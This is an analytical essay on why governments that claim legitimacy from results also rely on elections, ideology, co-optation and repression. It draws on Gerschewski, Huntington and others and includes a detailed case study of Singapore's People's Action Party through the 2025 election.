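# Why governments that claim legitimacy from results still use elections, ideology, co-optation and repression

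## Ruling by results, and the four other supports

Every government has to give people some reason to obey it. An elected government can point to the vote that put it in office. A government that never faced a free vote, or that arranges its votes so that it is unlikely to lose, often points instead to results such as rising incomes, safe streets, and schools and hospitals that work. Performance legitimacy is the acceptance a ruler wins through such results. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, a brief from CDDRL, a Stanford University research centre, gives China and Singapore as examples of it and contrasts it with procedural legitimacy, which comes from the way rulers gain office.

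The rulers of both countries also do much more than deliver results. Singapore's governing party holds elections in which its opponents compete at a disadvantage. China's Communist Party promotes nationalism, consults the public and jails dissidents. If results win people over, it is not obvious why either party does these other things.

Legitimacy here means people's acceptance that a ruler has the right to rule, whether or not they are right to accept it. This usage goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. Some scholars still see a contradiction in "legitimate autocracy" (an autocracy is any government that is not a democracy). The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski sides with Weber. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski 2013) defines legitimation as the process of gaining support, which can range from active consent to mere toleration. Gerschewski (2018) returned to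 the concern that scholars who use the word for autocracies stretch it too far, or even fall into a trap that the rulers have set.

Tolerating a government falls far short of accepting its right to rule. Someone can be pleased with ten years of growth and still think the people in charge have no right to govern. The difference is hard to measure because people under surveillance censor what they tell interviewers, as El-Menshawy points out in *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying*.

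### The other supports

Besides results, rulers lean on elections, ideology, co-optation and repression.

Elections are useful to a governing party even when it has little chance of losing. They show national leaders which local officials are loyal and competent, and they give ambitious people a reason to stay inside the system. Such managed elections have real voters and real opponents, but the rules and conditions favour the governing party. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party won elections of this sort for decades, until it lost the presidency in 2000.

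Ideology is a public account of why the ruling group should rule, and it includes nationalism and official values. An extreme example is Juche, North Korea's doctrine of national self-reliance, which the country's rulers first mentioned in public in 1955.

Co-optation means tying possible rivals to the regime by giving them posts, money or influence. Burma's military rulers gave their officers separate areas of activity, so that each gained enough to stay loyal but none grew too strong.

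Repression can be soft or hard. Soft repression limits speech, assembly, organisation and candidacy through tools such as lawsuits and licensing. For example, a city might refuse the opposition a permit to march, or the government might revoke a newspaper's licence. Hard repression is violence against the person, such as killing, torture and long political imprisonment, as in North Korea's prison camps. Ordinary policing, which every state has, is neither.

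Consultation is closely related to these four supports. It covers the channels, such as hotlines, through which a government collects complaints and advice while keeping the power to decide.

### Three threats and three audiences

In his 2013 article, Gerschewski seeks to explain why some autocracies last and others collapse. He argues that ordinary people may rise up, opponents may organise resistance, and members of the elite may break away. To prevent this, rulers legitimate themselves to ordinary people, repress opponents and co-opt elites. Ordinary people go along because the regime seems right to them, or at least bearable, opponents hold back out of fear, and elites stay because they benefit. In his later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski keeps this pairing and adds that no ruler can fully carry out all three tasks, and that they interfere with one another. Repressing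 popular discontent can reduce legitimacy, and favouring one part of the elite can alienate another.

Producing results is part of the first task. The 2013 article uses the political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific support, which people give a regime in return for having their demands met, and diffuse support, which attaches to what the regime is or represents. Growth, order and social security bring specific support, while ideology, religion, tradition and a leader's charisma bring diffuse support.

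So results work mainly on ordinary people. A general considering a coup will ask what he stands to gain, and last year's growth rate has little bearing on that. A committed opponent may admit that the trains run well and still want a different government. Results do affect both of them indirectly, because a satisfied public is less likely to support a coup or an uprising. Good results also help fund the other supports. Gerschewski compares most rulers to a plate spinner, who has to keep putting in effort from outside or the plates fall. When money runs out, the ruler has less for propaganda, police and buying loyalty all at once, so after a regime falls in a recession it is hard to tell which support failed first.

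He also expects certain supports to occur together. A regime that rests on a strong ideology can use it to justify hard repression of ideological enemies. A regime that rests on results would do better with soft repression and informal favours, since beating people conflicts with a promise of comfort and order. This was a hypothesis in 2013, and the later book tests it on 45 East Asian regimes.

The 2013 article proposes measuring specific support by growth rates, inflation, literacy, doctors per head, and the numbers of strikes and riots. The weakness of this approach is that all of these except strikes and riots measure what a government delivers. They are evidence of people's acceptance only if we already assume that delivery produces acceptance, which is the claim in dispute.

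### Why results might not be enough

A ruler who relies only on a good record needs people to credit him with it. But growth also comes from foreign demand, cheap technology, people's own work and sometimes reforms by an earlier government. Citizens cannot observe whether another government would have done as well, so the closest substitute is to compare their country with others. *Divergence of Modernization* (Park 2025), by the Warwick economist Hyungmin Park, presents a formal model in which an autocrat earns legitimacy by outperforming democracies. On that view, a ruler can maintain decent growth and still lose legitimacy because neighbouring democracies grew faster.

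Results can also stop. Suharto, who had ruled Indonesia for three decades, fell in 1998, within a year of the start of the Asian financial crisis. Democracies have recessions too, but voters can blame the party in power and keep the system. Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who named the "third wave" of democratic transitions that began in 1974, emphasized this difference. He wrote in *The Third Wave* that the legitimacy of authoritarian regimes came to rest almost entirely on performance, while that of democracies also rests on procedure.

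Spain is his best example. In the last years of Francisco Franco's dictatorship, unemployment averaged about 3 per cent and the economy grew about 7 per cent a year. In the first years of democracy, unemployment climbed to 20 per cent and growth fell below 2 per cent. The share of Spaniards who thought democracy the best system for their country fell from 77 per cent in 1978 to 69 per cent in 1980, but it reached 85 per cent in 1983, after voters had replaced the government with the Socialists. People ruled by an autocrat who relies only on results have no such outlet for discontent. El-Menshawy thinks rulers whose regimes centre on one person are the most exposed, since they have no separate administration to blame.

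Even past success wins less support over time. Gerschewski cites Beatriz Magaloni's study of Mexico, in which young voters who did not remember the ruling party's successful years voted it out.

Economic success can also weaken a government that claims legitimacy from results. Huntington (1991), in *Democracy's Third Wave*, lists five causes of the transitions to democracy between 1974 and 1990. One is that authoritarian regimes could not keep up their performance. Another is the economic growth of the 1960s, which raised living standards, spread education and enlarged the urban middle class. Together, these make up what he called the performance dilemma, in which rulers lose their claim to rule if they fail to deliver, but create a public that starts asking for a say if they succeed.

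South Korea is the standard example. Its military governments built industries and universities, schooling paid, and parents who had known severe poverty put their money into it. In 1987 students and urban professionals forced the regime to accept direct presidential elections. Park turns the story into steps:

1. The ruler builds up the state's capacity, which raises the returns to education, so parents buy more of it.
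2. Education makes the young more productive, and it also makes some of them readier to join a protest against the ruler.
3. The ruler falls if the number who join passes a threshold.
4. Seeing this coming, the ruler invests heavily while few people have schooling and cuts back once many do, even though the country then grows more slowly.

Performance legitimacy delays the fourth step but does not remove it. A ruler who outperforms the democracies faces less danger and can go on investing. But as the educated population grows, the level of performance needed rises, and the ruler eventually stops investing.

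The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best. Park finds, across many countries, that in autocracies that later became democracies, wider secondary schooling went along with slower growth, as one would expect if worried rulers were holding back. But he selected those autocracies by their later outcome, and he presents the pattern as descriptive, not causal. The older claim that wealth brings democracy is also disputed. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that income per head stops predicting democracy once the analysis allows for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Critics reply that this method filters out changes that take generations. Education has held up better than income as a predictor of democracy.

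Survey data on people's values are consistent with Huntington's argument. The Asian Barometer Survey questioned people in 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016, according to Democracy Digest (2020). Andrew Nathan of Columbia University reports in The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* that in all but two of the countries, people with traditional values granted their regime more legitimacy, whether or not it was a democracy, while people with liberal democratic values were more critical of their government. Policies that deliver growth also modernise a society and erode its traditional values. The survey findings are correlations, and they don't show how fast traditional values erode or whether a government can replace them with new ones that suit it.

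The sociologist Dingxin Zhao has argued that performance legitimacy in China is unstable because its promises are concrete, so people can check them and a broken one brings trouble immediately. A growth target for next year has a deadline, while a promise of national greatness has none. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because ideologies make promises too. East Germany's rulers promised a socialist utopia, came under pressure in the 1970s to show practical results, and failed to deliver them. Citizens ended up measuring the official claims against daily life, and the regime collapsed.

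Finally, a ruler who silences people stops hearing about his failures. Gerschewski opens his later book with a memo that an East German diplomat in North Korea sent home in 1967. An older woman came to vote and found an unsharpened pencil in the booth. When she politely asked what to do with her ballot paper, officials made her drop it in the box. They secured her vote but learned nothing about what she thought of them. This ignorance is especially harmful to a ruler who claims legitimacy from results, because a bad harvest or poisoned milk that nobody dares to report is a failure to deliver them. Strictly, the problem comes from repression. A ruler who relied on results alone and left his critics free would hear plenty of bad news, but the public would hear it too.

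### Using a support and needing it

All of this gives rulers reasons to want other supports, but it does not show that they need them. An autocrat who loses power may lose his fortune, his freedom or his life, so it makes sense for him to keep any support that has even a small chance of saving him, and he may keep more than he needs. A government that rigs its elections slightly might have won them fairly, and one that arrests a hundred critics might have been safe leaving them free. Rulers' use of these supports shows what they fear, but their fears may be wrong.

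Gerschewski's theory does not close this gap. He says in a footnote that he does not expect a regime to become unstable automatically when the factors that explain stability are absent. A regime supported by all three pillars may therefore have been able to survive with two.

The important claim is about what performance legitimacy would do alone, if results kept a ruler in power with no other support beyond the ordinary policing that every state has. No well-known government is a clean example. An AI authority, meaning an AI system that makes binding public decisions itself instead of advising the people who make them, could come closer than any government has if good results were its only support.

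Only cases where results or one of the other supports is missing can show whether a government that rules by results needs those supports. One kind of case is a regime that keeps delivering but lacks one support. If people turn against it while incomes and services hold up, results were not enough without that support. If it lasts, it could do without that support, at least while it had the others. The other kind is a regime whose results collapse. Suppose two governments suffer the same slump, and the one with working elections and a loyal elite survives while the other falls. Then the supports mattered, though good results had hidden this in better years. Every economy has a slump sooner or later, so a ruler who means to stay in power needs even the supports that matter only in bad times.

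Gerschewski describes how Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski use statistics to look for over-insurance. They predict how many parties a dictator should allow in the legislature from the conditions he faces, such as how he came to power, how often the leadership has changed and how much mineral wealth he has. They then compare the prediction with the actual number and look at how long dictators last when they allow more or fewer parties than predicted.

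All of these tests have flaws. Slumps differ in depth, and a government with strong supports may also manage its economy better. A ruler who lacks a support has usually either dropped it because he felt safe without it or lost it because an outside power took it away. Protest is the most visible sign that people have stopped accepting a ruler, but it is a poor measure where repression is heavy, because people may stay off the streets out of either contentment or fear.

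## Singapore's managed elections

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, since 1959. It has won every general election since independence in 1965, with at least 60 per cent of the vote each time. Voters have a real choice, and about a third of them vote for its opponents. The counting is honest. Ostwald and Riambau (2021), in *Voting Behavior under Doubts of Ballot Secrecy*, found no record of ballot stuffing, vote buying, altered counts or threats to voters. The PAP gains its advantage before the vote, by writing the rules and by having far more resources and friendlier newspaper coverage than its opponents.

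Singapore is also one of the world's richest countries per head. A government with that record could expect to win a fair election, so what it gains from tilted ones is less obvious.

### How the rules work

Parliament has 97 elected seats. Fifteen constituencies elect one member each. The other 82 seats belong to 18 group representation constituencies (GRCs), where each party runs a team of four or five candidates and voters choose between teams. The team with the most votes wins every seat in the constituency.

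If a GRC consists of five neighbourhoods of equal size, and the opposition wins 60 per cent of the vote in one and 45 per cent in each of the others, it has 48 per cent overall and wins no seats. With five separate seats it would win one. The same arithmetic can help an opposition party once it is strong enough. The Workers' Party, the largest opposition party, holds ten elected seats, nine of them from two GRCs. But no opposition party won a GRC until 2011, more than twenty years after the PAP introduced them.

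The government defends group representation constituencies (GRCs) as a guarantee of minority representation. About three quarters of citizens are ethnically Chinese, and every team must include at least one candidate from a minority. This is a real benefit, but a team of two would provide it just as well as a team of five.

Large teams also make it harder to compete. Each candidate puts down a deposit of S$13,500 and loses it if the team wins less than an eighth of the vote. A party contesting a five-seat constituency therefore risks S$67,500 and must find five people willing to oppose the government in public. Before 2011 the opposition left many seats uncontested. In 2025 no other party stood in the five-seat Marine Parade–Braddell Heights GRC, so the PAP won all five seats without a vote. The PAP also tends to put a cabinet minister in each team, so voting for the opposition means voting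 to remove a minister.

The electoral map changes shortly before each election. In 2025 a committee began its review on 22 January and reported on 11 March. It created six single-member constituencies and merged five old ones into neighbouring constituencies. Singapore voted less than eight weeks later, on 3 May, after a nine-day campaign. A neighbourhood that an opposition party has canvassed for years can end up in a different constituency. The Progress Singapore Party blamed redrawn boundaries for its defeat in West Coast–Jurong West, but according to a commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025), boundaries move at every election and can shift votes either way.

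Losing opposition candidates can still enter Parliament. If the opposition wins fewer than 12 seats, its losing candidates with the highest vote shares become non-constituency members until the total reaches 12. In 2025 two Workers' Party candidates qualified this way. The scheme guarantees some critics in Parliament, so voters who want only that have less reason to vote against the PAP.

Finally, the PAP has tied some of the results it delivers, including everyday services, to how people vote. Since 1988 members of Parliament have used town councils to run the public housing estates where most Singaporeans live. Lee Kuan Yew, then prime minister, defended the change by arguing that voters would choose more carefully if a dishonest or incompetent member could damage their own estate. But Weiss points out in *Elections without democracy* that only PAP members can draw on substantial funds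 for improvements. Before the 1997 election the party announced that estates with low support for it would wait longer for upgrading.

Singapore's group representation constituencies (GRCs) and town councils both date from 1988. In the 1984 election, the People's Action Party (PAP), which was used to winning 70 per cent or more of the vote, lost two seats and its share of the vote fell.

### The 2025 result

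In 2025 the PAP won 65.57 per cent of the vote and 87 of 97 seats (Abdul Aziz, 2025, *Singapore GE2025*). In 2020 it had won 61.24 per cent and 83 of 93. The table adds the two elections before 2020 and the number of seats the party would have won if seats had been proportional to votes.

| Election | PAP share of votes | PAP seats | PAP share of seats | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
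| 2011 | 60.14% | 81 of 87 | 93% | 52 |
| 2015 | 69.86% | 83 of 89 | 93% | 62 |
| 2020 | 61.24% | 83 of 93 | 89% | 57 |
| 2025 | 65.57% | 87 of 97 | 90% | 64 |

The PAP's seats barely track its share of the vote. Between 2015 and 2020 its vote share fell by almost nine percentage points, but it kept the same number of seats. In 2025 it regained half of the lost vote share, and its share of seats rose by half a point.

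The gap between votes and seats alone proves little about unfairness. Singapore took its voting system from Britain. The leading candidate or team in each constituency wins every seat there, so the largest party usually gets a larger share of seats than of votes. If every constituency voted like the country as a whole, the PAP would win all 97 seats. The system can be harsh even on a party with plenty of support. The Workers' Party won 50.1 per cent of the vote in the eight constituencies where it stood, according to *Valence Rules* (Ong, 2025), but took only three of them.

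The PAP's seat bonus matters most around two thirds of the seats, the share a party needs to amend the constitution. In 2025 that meant 65 seats, one more than a proportional share would have given the PAP, though the comparison is rough because parties and voters would behave differently under another system. The PAP has never fallen below two thirds, and that majority allows it to rewrite the electoral system.

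*Explaining Elections in Singapore* (Oliver and Ostwald, 2018) tested whether the rules also win the PAP votes, using its vote share in each constituency in 2011 and 2015. It examined the size of the GRC team, whether a constituency had more or fewer voters than it should, and whether the boundary committee had newly created it. All three pointed in the direction critics would expect, but none had a statistically significant effect. A sitting member running again mattered more, with an advantage of between 6.5 and 10.1 points.

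Their result is weaker evidence that the rules are fair than it first appears. There were only 29 constituencies in 2015, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. The test also compares constituencies with each other, so it can't detect rules that hurt the opposition everywhere, such as a short campaign or a high deposit. And it measures votes, while much of the GRCs' effect is on how votes become seats. Oliver and Ostwald themselves report that the political scientists Netina Tan and Bernard Grofman found a "suspicious" pattern in new single-member constituencies. Before both elections, the committee had carved these out of GRC strongholds or placed them at the strongholds' edges.

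The evidence suggests that the PAP would have won under fairer rules, with a smaller majority and more seats in doubt.

### Collecting a mandate

If the PAP would win anyway, elections must serve some purpose besides keeping it in office. Lee Morgenbesser, a political scientist at Griffith University in Australia, argues in *Timing is Everything?* that the purpose is legitimacy, and that since 1959 the PAP has timed elections to obtain a mandate. The mandate might endorse its response to an event or its execution of a policy, or reward its past performance. The prime minister can call an election at any point in a five-year term, so the governing party chooses both the date and what it asks voters to endorse.

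Morgenbesser calls what the party gains "autonomous legitimacy", the acceptance a regime wins by appearing to follow established rules and shared beliefs about how people should come to power. He describes this conformity as feigned because the contest is not fair. His account builds on Gerschewski's three pillars of legitimation, repression and co-optation, and he thinks scholars had neglected the first in favour of the other two.

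Voters appear to have rewarded the PAP in 2015, when its vote rose by almost ten points in an election held within months of the fiftieth anniversary of independence and the death of Lee Kuan Yew. But good timing does not guarantee such gains, as the 2020 election showed. The government held it during the pandemic, and observers expected frightened voters to rally to the party. Instead, the PAP won its third-lowest vote share since independence and its lowest share of seats (Oliver and Ostwald 2020).

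In *The autocratic mandate*, Griffith University's summary of his research, Morgenbesser writes that most citizens accept the PAP because of its performance, governance and values, and that unfair elections do it very little harm. If people already accept the party for those reasons, his argument leaves it unclear what elections add.

One answer is that an election gives a government a dated count of its support. Growth figures cannot show that most people chose the government, and after an election its critics have to explain why so few people voted for them. Most Singaporeans seem to accept the result. *Governance and GE 2025 Outcomes* (Mathew, Tay and Teo, 2025) reports that 83.7 per cent of 2,872 citizens surveyed after the vote agreed that the results reflected the will of the people, though at least a third of those agreed only "somewhat". This figure measures trust in the result, which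 is close to, but not the same as, accepting the PAP's right to rule. The survey also offered no neutral answer, which pushes people towards agreeing. YouGov's *Most citizens want the new government to prioritize action* (2025) puts satisfaction with the outcome at 56 per cent overall and 47 per cent among the youngest voters.

The advantage is easiest to see with a new leader. Lawrence Wong became prime minister in May 2024, the fourth since independence. Credit for the decades of growth belonged to his predecessors and the party, but he could claim the 2025 election result as his own. His predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, said it was vital for Wong to win "a good mandate" to show Singaporeans and the world that he had the country's full support, according to The Vibes. Wong called the result a clear signal of trust and confidence. Heijmans (2025), in *Singapore voters seek stability as Trump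 roils global trade*, reported that the result gave him the backing to finish bringing a new generation into the cabinet and to enter trade talks with the United States more confidently.

The PAP's record alone would have offered little proof in 2025 that people accepted Lawrence Wong as prime minister. The party uses elections to settle a succession, which dynasties and communist parties do in other ways.

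The PAP gets this benefit only if people believe the vote means something. In *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box*, Higashijima argues that a ruler who manipulates an election heavily loses the benefits of holding it, while one who leaves it completely open may not win by much. He also argues that rulers who can win support by spreading economic benefits need less fraud. Singapore fits this well, since its votes are counted honestly under rules that favour the PAP. The party's good record in government seems to let it keep that advantage small enough for elections to be worth holding.

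### What the party learns

Elections also show the PAP where it is losing support while it is still safely in office. After the 2020 setback, which was partly due to younger voters, the government made public housing easier to get and repealed an old law against sex between men. Heijmans reports both as attempts to win those voters back. The party does not always use this information to govern better. After its losses in 1984, it responded partly by changing the election rules.

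The PAP can learn little from a vote about why someone is unhappy, and elections come only every four or five years. Between elections, it holds weekly evening Meet-the-People Sessions, where residents bring their problems to their member of Parliament. David Marshall, Singapore's first chief minister, started the sessions in 1955 to break down the arrogance of the colonial civil service, and the PAP copied them. For *Complementary Institutions in Authoritarian Regimes*, Ong (2015) spent a year taking part in one and interviewed a dozen volunteers.

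A resident collects a queue number and explains the case to a volunteer, who writes it up. The member then meets the resident and signs a letter of appeal to the relevant government agency. Most cases are about housing, money or immigration. Lee Hsien Loong counted nearly 2,800 residents and more than 5,500 letters from his own sessions in 2012. Ong estimates about 135,720 letters a year nationwide, assuming that each of the 87 members saw 30 residents a week and wrote one letter for each.

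Ong thinks the governing party's letters to its own government are valuable because the PAP has restricted the press and public protest, and so has fewer other ways to hear complaints. The information travels upwards by several routes. Party branch secretaries compare notes every month, agencies see the same problem repeatedly, and members raise cases in Parliament when an agency will not change its position. In 2014 the government extended a scheme that lets elderly people sell part of the lease on their flat back to the state. Lee introduced the change by describing an imaginary pensioner, Mr Tan, who did not qualify and went to his member of Parliament to appeal. This suggests, but does not prove, that such appeals had reached the top.

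The sessions also help maintain the party's organisation. About 15 volunteers run each one, and many become friends and stay on as members. Ong argues that without this weekly routine the PAP would be much more likely to decay, as the communist parties of Eastern Europe did. This is a thought experiment, and he says such institutions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a regime to last. He also rejects the idea that the sessions buy votes, since members must help anyone who turns up, whatever their politics.

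None of this strictly requires elections, and Chinese officials have come to study the sessions for use in a system without competitive elections. Elections add a count of the party's support that isn't distorted by politeness. A resident asking for help with the rent has good reason to be polite to the politician signing the letter, but can still vote against him a year later.

### Are the votes just verdicts on performance?

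A critic could object that all these explanations are too complicated, and that Singaporeans vote for their government because they approve of its record. On this view, elections measure performance legitimacy but add nothing to it.

Oliver and Ostwald's 2018 article offers the best support for this view. Political scientists call an issue a valence issue when almost everyone wants the same thing, such as growth or safe streets, and the parties compete over who can deliver it. The article argues that this is how Singaporeans vote. Most opposition parties hardly differ from the PAP on policy. They promise to do the same job better, or to keep an eye on the people doing it. In a 2015 survey by the political scientist Bridget Welsh, 71 per cent of respondents gave the party, its leaders or the candidates as their main consideration. Only 11 per cent named issues, 10 per cent government benefits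 and 2 per cent fear of voting against the government. (People who are afraid may not say so to an interviewer.)

Singaporeans call a party credible if it looks trustworthy, competent and professional. In 2015, 93 per cent of them considered the PAP credible, compared with 71 per cent for the Workers' Party and 26 per cent for the small National Solidarity Party. Oliver and Ostwald found that the PAP did better where it faced a less credible opponent. When the difference in credibility widened by one standard deviation, the PAP's vote share rose by about three points, after they controlled for the electoral rules, ethnicity and income. The parties' policy differences did not predict its vote share. Credibility also best explained the 2020 swing against the PAP.

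The 2025 figures closely fit this pattern. After the election, the Institute of Policy Studies, a research centre in Singapore, asked people to rate the parties' credibility. The PAP's average score had slipped from 4.1 to 3.9 out of 5, level with the Workers' Party (Mothership, 2025). The two parties split the vote almost evenly where they competed, while the PAP won a little over 70 per cent elsewhere, as estimated from the national totals. The Workers' Party achieved this although prosecutors had recently taken its leader, Pritam Singh, to court.

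But credibility explains the differences between places better than it explains the national result. The PAP's credibility rating fell slightly between 2020 and 2025, yet its vote share rose by more than four percentage points. Analysts Heijmans interviewed attributed the gain to fear of a trade war. About three weeks before polling day, the government had cut its growth forecast for the year to between 0 and 2 per cent. If voters were judging the PAP on results, they were either rewarding results from years ago or trusting it to cope with bad ones to come.

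Satisfaction with the government's work supports the same conclusion. Mathew and colleagues compared satisfaction scores on 28 issues, from the cost of living to defence, in surveys from the 2015 and 2025 elections. Scores were higher in 2025 on 24 of them, yet the PAP's vote share fell from 69.86 per cent to 65.57 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two surveys may not have reached the same kinds of people. Still, if people had voted only on performance, the PAP's share should have risen.

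Many voters also want checks on the government, which a verdict on its performance leaves out. In the Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Post-Election Survey 2025* (2025), 74 per cent called the cost of living a very important issue and 69 per cent said the same of good and efficient government, both records. But 80 per cent rated checks and balances in Parliament as important or very important. A commentary that Brookings published on the 2015 election described voters who wanted the opposition as a "co-driver". Such voters want the PAP to govern and the opposition to watch it. Because the PAP is certain to win, they can vote for the opposition with little risk of putting it in government.

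The PAP helped to create the standard by which voters judge it. In 1963 its main rival was the Barisan Sosialis, a left-wing party that had split from it and won 33 per cent of the vote to the PAP's 47. That year the security forces detained 130 leftists, including many of the Barisan's leaders, and the party never recovered. Historians still argue over whether the detainees were a communist threat or just political opponents. Either way, the PAP no longer had a serious ideological rival, and Oliver and Ostwald argue that it then used schools, housing and public campaigns to make competence what voters cared about. It also recruits from the civil service and claims credit for decades of state-led growth. No other party has ever held a ministry, so voters can only compare the PAP's record with other parties' promises. Town councils are a partial exception, because the Workers' Party has a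 record of running them.

The objection is right that most Singaporeans sincerely vote for the party they think most competent, but the PAP has spent sixty years shaping the options they have to judge.

### Doubts about the secret ballot

Some people vote for the PAP without preferring it. Every ballot paper carries a number, a practice that dates from 1947, under British rule. The numbers have kept alive a rumour that the government can trace votes. People who believe it worry about losing their place in the queue for a flat or a school, or about their careers if they work for the state. Ostwald and Riambau found no evidence that the government traces votes or punishes individuals. But the state houses over 80 per cent of the population and is the largest employer, so even a faint suspicion can affect how people vote.

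The government says that the number on each ballot paper prevents fraud. The Elections Department Singapore's *Safe Custody of Ballot Papers* explains that officials seal the ballot boxes in front of the candidates' agents, who can follow them to the count and then to the Supreme Court. Officials keep the papers there for six months, then destroy them. The opposition agrees that the vote is secret. In *Is Your Vote Secret?*, Giam, a Workers' Party member of Parliament, describes watching the boxes burn at an incineration plant. He warns that opposition supporters who spread the rumour that the vote isn't secret may frighten people out of voting for the party they prefer. MARUAH, a Singaporean human rights group, wanted the government to change the practices that feed this fear. The Online Citizen lists them as the numbered papers, the lack of privacy where people mark their ballots, the calling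 out of voters' names and public references to how particular precincts voted.

In an online survey just after the 2020 election, Ostwald and Riambau found that about 28 per cent of voters doubted the ballot was secret. The figure was 25 per cent in studies of the United States and 37 per cent in studies of Argentina, so Singapore is not unusual. About 11 per cent believed the government punishes individuals who vote against it, and 5 per cent said they had voted for the PAP against their real preference because of this. The best predictor of doubt was a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories. Civil servants, who would have the most to lose if votes were not secret, doubted less than other people.

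Ostwald and Riambau then recalculated the 2020 election without these votes. If 3 per cent of voters had switched to the opposition, the PAP would have won five fewer seats. If 5 per cent had switched, it would have won twelve fewer, leaving it with 71 of 93. Five per cent is probably too high, because some opposition voters want a stronger opposition but not a change of government, and they might return to the PAP if its majority looked shaky. In both cases the party keeps its two-thirds majority.

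## Official values, recruitment and legal pressure in Singapore

Between elections, the PAP also maintains its rule by teaching its account of why it should govern, recruiting able people before they can join its opponents, and using the law to make opposing it expensive.

### Pragmatism and meritocracy

PAP leaders call themselves pragmatists and say they judge a policy by whether it works, whatever its ideology. So the state owns most of the land and builds most of the housing, as a socialist government might, but keeps taxes low and welcomes foreign companies. The doctrine also makes it easy to change course. The government refused for decades to allow casinos, then approved two in 2005 because it expected them to bring tourists and jobs.

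Pragmatism is still an ideology, because someone has to decide what counts as working. For the PAP, that has mostly meant national survival and economic growth. In *Singapore*, the political scientist Kenneth Paul Tan quotes the minister Teo Chee Hean, who said in 1994 that governing was like football, not chess: "Stop moving and the rest of the world will run rings around us." On that view, long public debate is a disadvantage. People who think citizens have a right to be heard even when it slows things down disagree with the PAP about values, and growth figures cannot settle that disagreement.

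The party's other doctrine is meritocracy, the principle that posts should go to the ablest people whatever their family or race. Schools sort children by examination, and the state pays for the best students to attend leading universities in return for years of government service. The PAP can point to good results as evidence that it has governed well, and meritocracy gives people a reason to expect this to continue, since the ablest people are running the government.

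Singapore has written the principle into the rules for its presidency, an elected office with a veto over spending the national reserves. A candidate must have held a top public post or run a very large company. In the 2011 election, the government's preferred candidate won 35.2 per cent of the vote and an outspoken former PAP backbencher won 34.8 per cent (Tan and Wong, 2016, *The Evolution of Political Legitimacy in Singapore*). Parliament tightened the rules in 2016. The next election, which the new rules also reserved for Malay candidates, had only one qualified candidate, so no vote was held.

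Meritocracy can also turn people against the government. According to Tan, many ordinary Singaporeans resented an elite they saw as arrogant and lacking empathy. In a 2016 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 74 per cent of Singaporeans trusted their government, but the gap in trust between well-informed people and everyone else was 17 points, against a global average of 12. People who lose a fair contest may accept the winners' right to govern, but they are less likely to do so if the winners' children keep winning.

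### The Shared Values and the Asian values argument

Pragmatism and meritocracy give people no reason to stand by a government that stops producing results. A consistent pragmatist would replace it, and a talented graduate might emigrate. Country Studies' *Singaporean Identity* describes the national ideal as a tough-minded individualism combined "somewhat uneasily" with Asian tradition. Tan thinks an exchange of results for support is necessary but cannot secure lasting legitimacy, and that this is why the state also seeks moral authority and emotional appeal.

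By the 1980s Singapore was proud of its wealth, but there was also a fear that the country was becoming a "pseudo-Western society" of individualists, as Lim (2020) explains in *One People, One Nation, One Singapore*. This is close to Huntington's performance dilemma, in which growth creates a public that wants more say. The PAP had also lost votes in 1984.

In October 1988 Goh Chok Tong, then first deputy prime minister, proposed a national ideology for Singaporeans of all races and faiths. According to the National Archives of Singapore's *Our Shared Values*, the government later gave it the milder name "Shared Values", and in January 1991 it presented a white paper to Parliament. Parliament adopted five values:

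- putting the nation ahead of any one community, and society ahead of oneself
- treating the family as the foundation of society
- respecting individuals and giving them the community's support
- settling differences by consensus instead of conflict
- keeping harmony between races and religions

The committee behind the white paper consulted ethnic and religious groups. According to the National Library Board (2004), it left democracy and meritocracy off the list of values because the list concerned the relation between individual and society, and because the national flag already stood for some of the political values. The Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Sets Values as Moral Anchor* reported that the original aim was to stop Singapore becoming too Westernised, that the final list avoided political and religious controversy, and that Parliament did not make it enforceable.

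None of the five values mentions the PAP, but they favour consensus over conflict, which puts an organised opposition at a disadvantage. Goh announced the white paper in his first New Year's address as prime minister, together with the bill for an elected president, which would restrain any future government that Singaporeans elected unwisely. The white paper asked citizens to put the nation first.

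Sebastian (2021) traces Singapore's later promotion of "Asian values" abroad to this domestic debate. In the 1990s, Lee Kuan Yew and other Asian leaders argued that Asian societies put family, order and consensus ahead of individual rights. They said that liberal democracy had grown out of Western culture, so Western governments should not judge Asian ones by it, and that East Asia's growth showed its own approach worked. Kim Dae-jung, the South Korean dissident who later became president, replied that Asia had democratic traditions too, such as the ancient Confucian teaching that people may overthrow a king who rules badly. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Asia is too varied to have one set of values.

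The argument is also hard to reconcile with the white paper. If Singaporeans had simply inherited these values, the government would not have needed to publish them. The argument's defenders can answer that prosperity was eroding the values and someone had to preserve them. But that means the culture was already changing, which makes it harder to say that liberal democracy does not suit it.

Asian values were useful to a government that claims legitimacy from results because they changed what people compared. If people judge an autocrat against democracies, as in Park's model, rich democracies are a difficult comparison for Singapore because their citizens have both money and political rights. A Singaporean who accepts the Asian values argument will compare incomes, crime and schools, where Singapore does well, and leave out political rights.

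It is hard to tell how much all this persuaded people. The Asian Barometer surveys found that people with traditional values tend to be more accepting of their regime, so a government has a motive to promote those values, but it may not succeed. Meritocracy probably matters more, given how much weight Singaporean voters put on competence. The older theme has lasted, though. In August 2025 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for a "we first" society, which *Want a we first society* (Thomas and Lee, 2025) connects to the first of the 1991 values.

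### Recruiting possible rivals

The PAP seeks out people who have already succeeded in the civil service, the armed forces, law, medicine and business, rather than waiting for politicians to work their way up. It invites them to tea and interviews the promising ones several times. In 2025 David Neo, who had recently been chief of army, and Jeffrey Siow, a senior civil servant, became acting ministers within weeks of winning their first seats. Ministerial pay makes the offer easier to accept. A 2012 review set a new minister's salary at about S$1.1 million a year, based on the incomes of the country's top earners.

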